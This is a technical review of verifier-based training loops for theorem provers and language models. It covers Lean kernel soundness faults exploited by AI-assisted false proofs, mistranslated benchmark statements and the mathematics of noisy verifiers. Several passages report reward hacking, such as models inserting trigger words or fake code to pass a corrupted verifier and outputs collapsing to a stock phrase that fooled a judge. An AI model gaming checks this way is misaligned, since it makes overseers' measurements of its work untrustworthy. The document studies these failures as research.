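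Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, checked which axioms each compiled proof in their experiments depended on. Lean users mark a missing proof with the word `sorry`, and evaluation programs usually search for that word. Some of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's PutnamBench proofs passed this search but still depended on the unproved assumption that `sorry` introduces. The audit removed 4 proofs from ordinary sampling with 32 attempts per problem and 8 with 128 attempts. The corresponding numbers for tree search were 11 and 19. Vamshi and Yang do not conclude that tree search caused the higher numbers. The audit does show that it is unsafe to add proofs to a training set only because they compile.

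Even the display of results can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Lean 4.33.1 marked a few meaningless lines as a checked proof of the theorem. The security company traced the error to a low-level text-handling function, not the kernel, while testing a code-review method with the language model GPT-5.6.

### The kernel faults of 2026

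Faults in the kernel are more serious because the rest of the system relies on it. Lean's developers fixed one on 22 July 2026. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean 4.32.1 release notes (2026). A malicious program could use the fault to make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, and therefore of anything, since any statement follows from a contradiction. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to interfere.

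Lean's developers recommend a separate program called Comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a pass guarantees that the submission proves the same statement as a trusted file, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the Lean kernel accepts it. The first condition addresses the weakness that LongCat-Flash-Prover exploited. The July 22 fault did not affect Comparator.

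On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that exploited a second fault in Lean's kernel. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one when it is odd. Mathematicians have tried to prove this for almost a century. Lean accepted Kumar's disproof, although it established nothing about the conjecture.

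Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the episode in a postmortem quoted at length in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel omitted a check on one part of an unusual kind of definition. This was a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers proposed a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

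The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not share the kernel's bug, but the old version had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before the report of the kernel bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

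Further fixes followed. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list five definite soundness faults, including the two from July, and one possible fault. Two of the five affected Comparator. Finding several faults in a few weeks may reflect closer inspection rather than a sudden decline in quality. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for the Collatz fault, suggested that AI models had only recently become good enough to find such a fault. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness faults too.

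None of this is evidence that ordinary Lean proofs are false. A normal proof could not have exploited the Collatz fault, because Lean's other checks would have caught the error. Exploiting it required a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel. But even an obscure fault could matter in a training loop, because a model that discovered one could exploit it on every theorem. The replacement rule would then select the exploit wherever it was shorter than a valid proof.

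Human reviewers offer some protection. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, people who inspected the Collatz disproof could see that it was illegitimate, and so could the language model Claude. The post also describes a disagreement over whether a false proof will escape detection by both people and AI systems within a year. But when a loop processes hundreds of thousands of proofs, normally nobody would read them.

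### What independent checkers add

With a second checker, a false proof has to get past two programs. If each checker wrongly accepted 1% of a certain group of bad proofs, and their errors were unrelated, only 0.01% would pass both. This calculation can fail when someone searches for a proof that passes both checkers, because they can exploit a different fault in each, as the Collatz disproof shows. Training can amount to such a search if it rewards a model for passing both.

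Two checkers can also share a fault. The Collatz fault affected lean4lean, another checker for Lean proofs, because its developers had copied the design of the relevant part from the official kernel. Nanoda, which was written separately, did not have this fault. De Moura still recommends independent checking if users keep every checker up to date.

Lean's release notes (2026) of 28 July promise more testing and more independent kernels. Comparator can already run nanoda alongside the official kernel if users turn the option on, according to Lean's package registry. The Lean Kernel Arena, which runs different checkers on a common set of tests, lists more than fifteen entries in languages including C++, Rust, Haskell and C#. The checkers do not all give the same results, and a disagreement can reveal a fault.

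In a replacement loop, the developers could also keep every proof that has served as a target. If the checker later turns out to be faulty, they can run the corrected checker on the stored proofs, remove the invalid ones and restore the latest valid target for each problem. This would repair the training data, but undoing what the model had already learned from the invalid proofs would require retraining it from an earlier version.

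### Why resolution is easier to check

NeuRes's resolution proofs need a much simpler checker. It only has to confirm that each step applies the resolution rule correctly to clauses already available and that the last clause is empty.

Lean's kernel has to do far more than a resolution checker. It must decide whether two differently written expressions are equal by definition, which may require a long calculation, and whether the definitions of new kinds of mathematical objects are consistent. The Collatz fault was in the code that handles such definitions, a feature that resolution doesn't have.

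MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, a personal blog post, gives a rough idea of how much proof checkers differ in size. One independent Lean checker has more than 1,000 lines of code in its central file, and more than 5,000 including the modules it uses. A checker for Otter, an older resolution-based prover, has 362 lines. Otter works in first-order logic, so a checker for propositional resolution could be even smaller. A person can read 362 lines in an afternoon, though short programs can contain errors too.

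NeuRes also gives its network much less freedom. The network only picks clauses for an ordinary program to combine, so it cannot add an assumption or alter the formula. This division of labour, which Edinburgh LCF also uses, prevents the kind of cheating that the LongCat researchers found.

This simplicity comes with a narrower range of problems. Propositional formulas describe finite combinations of true and false, whereas Lean can express most of modern mathematics. That range makes Lean more useful to mathematicians, but it also gives them more ways to write a statement they did not mean.

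### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean's reference manual warns that rechecking a proof is meaningful only if one believes the formal statement. For example, suppose an exercise asks for a proof that $(a-b)(b-a)$ is never positive when $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, the second factor is the negative of the first, so the product is $-(a-b)^2$, which is never positive because a square is never negative.

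Now suppose that the translator declares $a$ and $b$ as Lean's natural numbers, which are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtraction of these numbers stops at zero, so Lean evaluates $2-3$ as 0. For $a=5$ and $b=3$, the two versions differ:

| | $a-b$ | $b-a$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Lean's natural numbers | 2 | 0 | 0 |

One of the two factors is now always zero, so the product is too. A model can prove the formal statement this way, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. But the proof doesn't involve squares, which are the reason the original claim is true. Under the same translation, a model could also prove that the product always equals 0, which is false in ordinary arithmetic.

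A sound verifier cannot detect a formal statement that misrepresents the original exercise, because the exercise is not part of its input. The induction still holds, so every target is a valid proof of the formal statement, but replacing a target with a better proof does not correct the statement itself.

Errors of this kind are common enough to matter. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used programs that look for typical mistakes to check 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, including miniF2F, which contained 10,318 problems, many of them counted more than once. The programs produced 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero, which Lean evaluates as zero, and 796 about subtraction that might give zero instead of a negative number. For 398 of the warnings, a machine-checkable certificate confirmed an error, such as a statement with a counterexample or contradictory assumptions.

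These counts are not error rates, because the same problem can appear in several versions and trigger several warnings, and many warnings are harmless. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had a language model review the warnings for ProverBench, it removed 35% of them without removing any confirmed errors. ProverBench alone accounts for 208 of the 398 certified errors, and 199 of its warnings concern axioms that would let a model assume what it has to prove. But the programs detect only certain mistakes, so they would miss a well-formed statement that means something other than what was intended.

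Mistranslations can make a problem either harder or easier. The researchers corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Correcting ProofNet statements that were weaker than intended lowered the provers' scores. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so a benchmark's score can look plausible even if many of its problems are faulty.

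If the checker is sound, an impossible statement uses up attempts but never yields an accepted proof. A weakened statement does yield one, often more easily than the intended problem would, so weakened statements can make up a larger share of the training data than of the original pool of problems. This is a particular concern for provers such as Goedel-Prover, which was trained largely on statements that language models had translated.

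Contradictory assumptions are an extreme case. An earlier version of a problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorial problems, assumed that no number smaller than $N$ was a period of a certain object. Under the formal definition, a trivial period smaller than $N$ always existed, so no object could meet the assumption. A prover could therefore derive any conclusion from it with a very short proof.

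Sometimes a proof reveals a mistake in the formal statement. Aristotle, a system developed by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124 in a public collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. The formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly short proof of a hard problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement. A loop that searches for ever shorter proofs might help find faulty statements, if its developers inspect the proofs that shrank the most as well as training on them.

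Language models can help compare an informal problem with its formal translation, but they are not reliable enough to decide alone whether the two match. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It had more difficulty with subtle translation errors than with missing assumptions or wrong definitions.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless use a language model to judge whether each translation has the right meaning. With access to the checking tools, LongCat-Flash-Prover successfully translated between 97.0% and 100% of the problems in each of seven benchmarks within eight attempts. But the same kind of judge had filtered its training data, so these scores partly measure how well the model has learned to satisfy that judge. Lean's kernel verifies the proofs of the translated statements, but whether those proofs answer the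 original problems still depends on a language model's judgment.

Resolution only partly avoids the problem of mistranslation. The NeuRes experiments generated their formulas directly as clauses, so there was no informal problem to mistranslate. But an engineer who wants to verify a circuit must first express the circuit and the desired property as clauses. If that translation is wrong, even a valid proof does not establish that the circuit has the property.

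### Choosing the wrong measure of quality

Choosing between two valid proofs requires a criterion for which is better. A bad criterion cannot make a training target invalid, but it can steadily replace good proofs with less useful ones.

The number of steps in a resolution proof is a reasonable measure if the aim is quick checking. Every step applies the same rule, so a proof with half as many steps will usually take less time to check, although longer clauses take longer to compare. The length of a Lean proof is a weaker guide, since some of the shortened proofs in *ProofOptimizer* ran more slowly.

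Shorter proofs are also not always easier to read. Removing an unused step makes a proof clearer, but replacing a page of reasoning with a single automatic command may hide why the theorem is true. That hardly matters if the only aim is to establish the result. A student and a verification engineer could reasonably prefer different proofs of the same theorem, and the replacement rule will keep the one preferred by whichever of them chose the measure.

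Developers can replace length with another measure that a program can compute, such as running time. Readability is harder to include because no simple program can score it. A language model could score it, but the loop would reward proofs that the model scores highly, and Lean could not check whether a person would find them clearer.

The criterion can also take account of what the model needs to learn. LongCat-Flash-Prover keeps one successful attempt per problem for the initial training in each round. To preserve variety, it chooses that attempt at random, with more weight on attempts that are shorter or use fewer tool calls, even though this makes some targets longer than necessary.

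## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes?

A faulty verifier can still improve a model, as long as it accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than incorrect ones. This difference can disappear during training if some incorrect solutions share a feature that makes the verifier always accept them. The risk is greater when the loop keeps only the shortest accepted solution.

Few tasks have a checker as strict as Lean's kernel, and even Lean pipelines have accepted false proofs. Many expert iteration loops rely on weaker checks, such as test cases, answer keys or language models that grade solutions.

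### How filtering changes the odds

A verifier's true positive rate, $a$, is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its false positive rate, $b$, is the share of incorrect solutions it accepts. A sound verifier has $b=0$.

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's solutions to some problem is correct. The verifier then accepts a share $ap$ of all solutions rightly and a share $b(1-p)$ wrongly. If the model trains on the accepted solutions until it reproduces exactly that mixture, its new share of correct solutions is

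$$p'=\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)}.$$

The effect is easier to see in terms of odds, the ratio of correct to incorrect solutions:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds by $a/b$. A model that is right 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. With rates of 95% and 10%, the first round multiplies this by 9.5 to give 2.375, or 70% correct. The second gives odds of about 22.6, or 96%. The table compares this verifier with three others:

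| True positive rate | False positive rate | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 83.8% | 33.6% | 20% | 38% | 61% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 60% | 20% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

The second row uses rates from a real verifier, a language model that judged answers to competition mathematics problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites these rates and those of a rule-based checker for the same benchmark, which rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no incorrect ones. In this calculation, the model being trained would be fully correct after one round with the rule-based checker.

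A verifier can reject most correct solutions and still be a good filter, because what matters is the ratio of the two rates. One that accepts 10% of correct and 1% of incorrect solutions multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 10, slightly more than the verifier in the first row does. But it accepts only 2.8% of the model's first solutions, compared with 27% for the verifier in the first row, so the model has to write about ten times as many to fill the same training set.

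On hard problems, even a good verifier at first accepts mostly wrong solutions. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, about 99% of the solutions accepted in the first round are incorrect. The odds of a correct solution still rise by a factor of 9.5 per round, and the model would reach 89% accuracy after four rounds. This improvement depends on training the model on enough accepted solutions to include some of the rare correct ones, and on the verifier's error rates staying the same as the model changes.

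### Random errors in reinforcement learning

Filtering simply drops rejected solutions, while reinforcement learning also makes them less likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what a faulty verifier does to GRPO, the algorithm that favours attempts scoring above the average for the same problem. In the simplest version of their model, the share $w$ of wrong solutions changes at the rate

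$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2,\qquad J=a-b,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong solutions die out. If it is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, nothing systematic happens. The dividing line is the same as for filtering, because $a/b$ is greater than 1 exactly when $a-b$ is greater than 0.

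The result assumes that the verifier's chance of error depends only on whether a solution is correct. The long-run prediction also requires $J$ to keep the same sign throughout training. The updates must be small, the model must already solve the problem sometimes, and training must not penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. With such a penalty, the share of wrong solutions settles somewhere between 0 and 1.

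Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a language model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems. Their program ran each solution against a set of tests and then changed some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 new problems at the first attempt. The table gives its score after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs:

| True positive rate | False positive rate | $J$ | New problems solved |
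|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Whether the verifier accepts correct or wrong programs more often matters a great deal. A verifier that accepted wrong programs only slightly more often destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

Two of the verifiers have the same $J$ of 0.3, but the one without false positives did better. The equation suggests that this is because a verifier without false positives rejects almost every solution when most are wrong, so the rewards vary little and $\sigma$ is small. If we treat all the problems as equally hard, the equation implies that learning at the start is about 2.3 times as fast with this verifier as with the other.

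Rad and colleagues also predict that random errors only slow learning down, so that a model trained with any positive $J$ eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would without errors. They acknowledge that their runs were too short to show this, and results from other experiments are mixed. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions in one study lowered a Qwen model's final mathematics score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another study, reversing just 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Gupta and Joshi point out that slower learning can lead to a lower final score if the training budget is limited or the model is penalized for moving away from its starting point. Neither explains the Llama collapse, so checking that $J$ is positive is a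 useful first test of a verifier but doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model can learn to exploit a verifier that accepts every solution with a particular feature, but not one whose verdicts change at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with deliberately corrupted verifiers.

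Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. A verifier that wrongly rejected correct answers in a common format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every attempt then earned the full reward, so training did little to favour more accurate answers, and the models' scores levelled off.

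The strangest results came from verifiers that accepted any solution containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for training with a perfect verifier. Both words earned the same reward, but "python" also led the models to write fake programs, which got in the way of solving the problem.

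Egashira and colleagues stress that a low false positive rate at the start does not rule out collapse. A variation on the filtering calculation shows how. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of those. Another 79% contain ordinary mistakes, and the verifier accepts 9% of those. The last 1% contain mistakes with a feature that makes the verifier always accept them. The overall false positive rate is about 10%, as in the first example.

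| Rounds completed | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Mistakes that always pass | Share the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 27% |
| 1 | 70% | 26% | 4% | 73% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.3% | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 95% |
| 60 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 98% |
| 100 | 11% | 0% | 89% | 99% |

The first three rounds remove the ordinary mistakes, which looks like a success, but nearly all the wrong solutions that remain are ones the verifier always accepts. By then the false positive rate has risen from 10% to 95%, level with the true positive rate. After that, each round slightly favours the wrong solutions. Accuracy falls below half after 59 rounds, but the acceptance rate keeps rising, so someone who watched only that rate would see steady progress.

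This is a clear case of drift. It doesn't contradict Rad and colleagues, who note that a verifier's rates can change during training and that their equation gives only the direction at each moment. Here $J$ starts at 0.85 and ends just below zero.

Real verifiers can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept answers containing only a stock opening phrase. After a model trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

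### Why keeping the shortest accepted solution is riskier

With plain filtering, a rare false positive remains a small part of the training data. The replacement rule keeps one solution per problem, so a false positive can become the only solution the model trains on for that problem.

Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a valid solution and a 1% chance of producing an invalid one that the verifier accepts. Under plain filtering, one accepted solution in 21 is invalid, or about 5%. Now let the model make 64 independent attempts. The chance that they include at least one false positive is

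$$1-0.99^{64}\approx 47\%.$$

If the false positives are shorter than all the valid solutions, each one that appears becomes the target. Almost half of the targets would then be invalid after one round, and 96% after five rounds if the chances stayed the same. A valid solution found later couldn't replace an invalid target, because the rule that kept targets from getting longer in NeuRes allows only shorter replacements.

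This is a worst case, because it assumes that false positives are always the shortest. If their lengths were distributed like those of valid solutions, the shortest accepted solution would be invalid one time in 21, as with filtering. The danger therefore depends on whether shortening a solution makes it more likely to contain an error that the verifier misses. That is plausible for a proof with a missing step or a program that skips a special case. In *Alien Coding*, programs kept for their speed gave wrong results on further terms more often than programs kept for their small size, so the choice of measure can affect how many errors get through.

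A long search needs a very reliable verifier. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5% over 64 attempts, no more than about one attempt in 1,250 can produce one. *ProofOptimizer* made 2,432 attempts per proof in its longest search, which lowers the limit to about one in 47,000. Lean's kernel can plausibly meet that standard for ordinary proofs, but a few test cases or a language-model judge probably can't.

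Several experiments test parts of this calculation, though not the replacement rule itself. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for the success rate in the simplest case, where a system makes repeated attempts and submits any solution the verifier accepts. With few attempts, the system does about as well as the verifier's true positive rate allows, as if there were no false positives. As attempts increase, its success rate levels off at the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which is the same 70% as before for the verifier with rates of 95% and 10%.

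The ceiling can be low even when most verdicts are right. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and a verifier picked one:

| Method of choosing | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Most common answer, no verifier | 45.5% |
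| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| One answer, no selection | 20.9% |

When 30% of its verdicts were reversed, the verifier did worse than a simple vote among the answers. A verifier that checked only the answer's format scored 21.3%, so it was practically useless for selection.

When a system searches for the solution with the most extreme score, more attempts may lower accuracy rather than just fail to improve it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reports an early example. A trained verifier scored each solution, and the system submitted the highest-scoring one. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then declined. The suggested explanation is that a larger search finds more solutions that fool the verifier. The score played the same role as length in the calculation, although the score was at least meant to measure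 correctness.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to a training loop in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both an answer the verifier accepted and one it rejected. Human experts then rechecked a sample of the accepted answers. They found that 28% were false positives on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Two language models that checked the same kind of sample found at most half as many errors, so relying on them would have made the verifier look much more reliable than it was.

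More searching did not produce a better model, either. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. The model averaged 21.7 on five tests when the pairs came from two attempts per problem, and 20.7 when they came from sixteen attempts, which supplied three times as many pairs. The difference is small, and the researchers also attribute it to the difficulty of learning from solutions that the model rarely writes. Still, the result is a reason not to add every solution that a long search finds.

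There is also evidence that short solutions can be better ones. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested picking the shortest of 32 written solutions, without a verifier. Among problems with both right and wrong attempts, this chose a right one 86.9% of the time on a number puzzle called Countdown and 69.9% of the time on school mathematics. Many wrong attempts were long because the model had tried one idea after another without success. On such tasks, a preference for short solutions would at first favor correct ones, but it might stop doing so once the model had learned through training to write briefly whether or not it had found the answer.

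### Retraining towards a biased verifier

The odds calculation treats a solution as either correct or incorrect. Many outputs, such as images, summaries and numerical estimates, are better or worse by degrees, and a verifier may favour ones that are slightly off. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of repeatedly retraining a model on outputs that such a verifier has accepted.

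The theory uses linear regression to estimate the parameters $\theta^*$ in $y=x^\top\theta^*+\text{noise}$. The verifier has its own estimate of the parameters, $\theta_c$, and accepts a data point if $y$ lies within a certain distance of $x^\top\theta_c$. Its bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^*$. The loop first fits a model to some real data. In each later round, the current model generates new data, the verifier filters them, and a new model trains only on the accepted points.

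Yi and colleagues proved that, for a suitable version of this loop, the estimate $\hat\theta_k$ after $k$ rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2\leq\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2+d\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\rho^{2(k-j)-1}}{n_j},$$

where $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $d$ is the number of parameters, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $n_j$ is the number of accepted points for each parameter. The first term shrinks with every round. The second disappears if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. What remains is an estimate that matches the verifier's $\theta_c$, whatever the truth is. A stricter verifier gets the model there faster but does not change the destination.

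A numerical example shows why early gains can reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's accepted range is centred on 11, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and 11. A model that starts at 8 moves to 9.5, then 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then climbs back towards 1. A model that starts at 14 approaches 11 from above, so its error falls from 4 towards 1. Both end up better than they began, but a model starting at 10.1 would end up worse.

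The range around 11 may well include the true value of 10, but the verifier accepts more outputs above 10 than below it. Each new model then learns the average of the accepted outputs.

In a 60-round simulation, the estimates converged on a biased verifier's parameters, as predicted. Yi and colleagues then tried generating images with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their generator started with 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds it produced new digits, and a second network, the verifier, kept the 10% it rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on all 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off. The best score on a measure of distance from real images was 21.17, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000.

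Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest ones, performance plateaued early or even declined. This fits the theory, but a verifier trained on less data is both more biased and less consistent, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of bias. It does show that the generator improved because filtering passed on some of the verifier's information about real images. The best verifier had seen 60,000 of them, and the generator only 500.

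The third experiment used XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. A language model with 135 million parameters wrote summaries, and the researchers retrained it on the 12.5% that shared the most words with the reference summaries. Over 15 rounds, its scores rose and then stabilised, while those of a model retrained without filtering hardly changed. The verifier had access to the reference for every article, and the final test used the same measure of word overlap. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can help with text, but it cannot show what would happen if the verifier were biased.

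### Leaky tests that did little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether training on incomplete software tests eventually spoils a model, as the theory of Yi and colleagues might suggest it must. Zhang fixed the main predictions and analysis in advance, then used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each version was trained five times, for 400 steps per run.

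On 292 new tasks, the model trained with the original tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower, with a 90% confidence interval for the loss from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had set a limit of 1.5 points on the loss beforehand, and the whole interval is below it. The model also did not learn to exploit the gaps more often. Of the solutions that the original tests rewarded, 14.5% failed the larger set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

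The reward was misleading, however, because it was 8.37 points higher on the original tests than on the larger set, with no matching gain in ability. Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set. Some were acceptable programs that faulty tests had rejected, but 47.57% contained real errors (confidence interval 36.4% to 60.5%). This figure is exploratory and depends on many individual judgements. Earlier versions of the criteria gave 68.84% and 59.91%. For two other small models, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

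The wrong programs seem to predate the training. Zhang collected new samples from the untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the same wrong output was at least as common in these samples as after training. Two of the models showed no increase in these errors when training was doubled to 800 steps, though for one of them the experiment could have missed a moderate increase.

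These findings are compatible with those of Yi and colleagues because the two kinds of verifier err differently. In the regression model, some wrong values pass more often than the true one, so every round moves the model towards them. Incomplete tests usually accept correct programs, but they also accept some wrong ones. Correct programs and accepted wrong programs earn the same reward, so training does not favour the wrong ones when both appear.

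The calculation with three kinds of solution gives the same answer. If the verifier accepts all correct solutions instead of 95%, the ratio stays at 20 correct solutions to each mistake that always passes, and accuracy rises to about 95% and stays there. The false positives neither spread nor disappear, much like those in Zhang's experiment. Rad and colleagues' model would predict that they die out because it gives all wrong solutions the same chance of passing. A given wrong program, however, passes the same tests every time.

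Errors can still outweigh correct solutions on particular problems. In about 12% of the groups of attempts with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the reward went to wrong code. Zhang found no sign that this share grew. But the models were small and the tasks short. A more capable model might find errors that pass more easily than a genuine solution, as happened with the "python" verifier.

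A replacement rule would also determine which program the loop keeps when a correct one and a wrong one pass the same three tests. Zhang's models got no extra reward for shorter programs, but a loop that keeps the shorter program would often keep a wrong one because it leaves out an awkward case.

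## What happens when the model judges its own solutions?

A model that trains on its own majority answers can at first improve about as quickly as one that trains on correct answers. If training continues, its agreement with itself often keeps rising while its accuracy falls. The outcome depends on how often the majority answer is right at the start, and on whether its mistakes on different problems push the model in the same direction.

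### Retraining on unfiltered outputs

In the simplest loop, which has no judge, a model generates data, a new model trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. Shumailov and colleagues described the result, known as model collapse, in 2024. Over the generations, the models lose the rarer parts of the original data and their outputs become more alike.

Chance alone can cause this. If an output has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model generates 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that the output never appears. The next model then has no example of it to learn from. If that model reproduces its training data exactly, neither it nor its successors will ever generate the output again.

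The same thing happens to a bell curve. Suppose that each generation fits a normal distribution to $n_k$ samples from the previous one, using the standard maximum-likelihood estimate. The variance then shrinks on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_{k+1}^2\right]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n_k}\right)\sigma_k^2.$$

With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations and to less than 1% after 500.

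Keeping the original data prevents the collapse in this example. If the original data always makes up half the training set, the variance of the whole set can never fall below half that of the original data. Generating more data each time also prevents the collapse. If the number of samples starts at 100 and doubles with every generation, the variance falls by only about 2% in total, however long the process runs. Filtering can also help, but if the external verifier is biased, the model eventually drifts towards the verifier's errors.

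Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, treats model collapse as related to, but distinct from, what happens when a model rewards itself. Model collapse can occur without a reward and without a preference for any particular answer.

### Majority voting as a reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a vote among a model's own answers in place of an answer key. For each problem the model writes 32 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct because the model itself preferred it. Each solution $y$ then earns the reward

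$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if its answer matches the majority answer,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the model. When researchers apply this kind of training to the very questions on which they will test the model, they call it test-time reinforcement learning.

The vote is useful only if agreement is a sign of correctness. It often is when mistakes are scattered, for the same reason that averaging removed inconsistent blunders in the chess experiments. But if the model makes the same mistake consistently, the wrong answer can win the vote.

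Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the model gives the wrong one 60% of the time. It answers in groups of three, each group's majority becomes a training example, and the next model reproduces the resulting mixture. If $p$ is the wrong answer's share, its share after one round is the probability that it wins at least two votes out of three:

$$p'=p^3+3p^2(1-p)=p^2(3-2p).$$

| Round | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Average agreement with the vote |
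|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 76% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 77% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | 91% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Agreement, the only thing that the loop can measure, improves in every round.

Larger votes make matters worse on this question. A vote among 101 samples picks the wrong answer about 98% of the time, compared with 65% for a vote among three. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general version for questions with two answers. If the model gives the correct answer with probability at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$, the chance that a vote among $m$ samples is wrong is at least

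$$1-e^{-2m\gamma^2},$$

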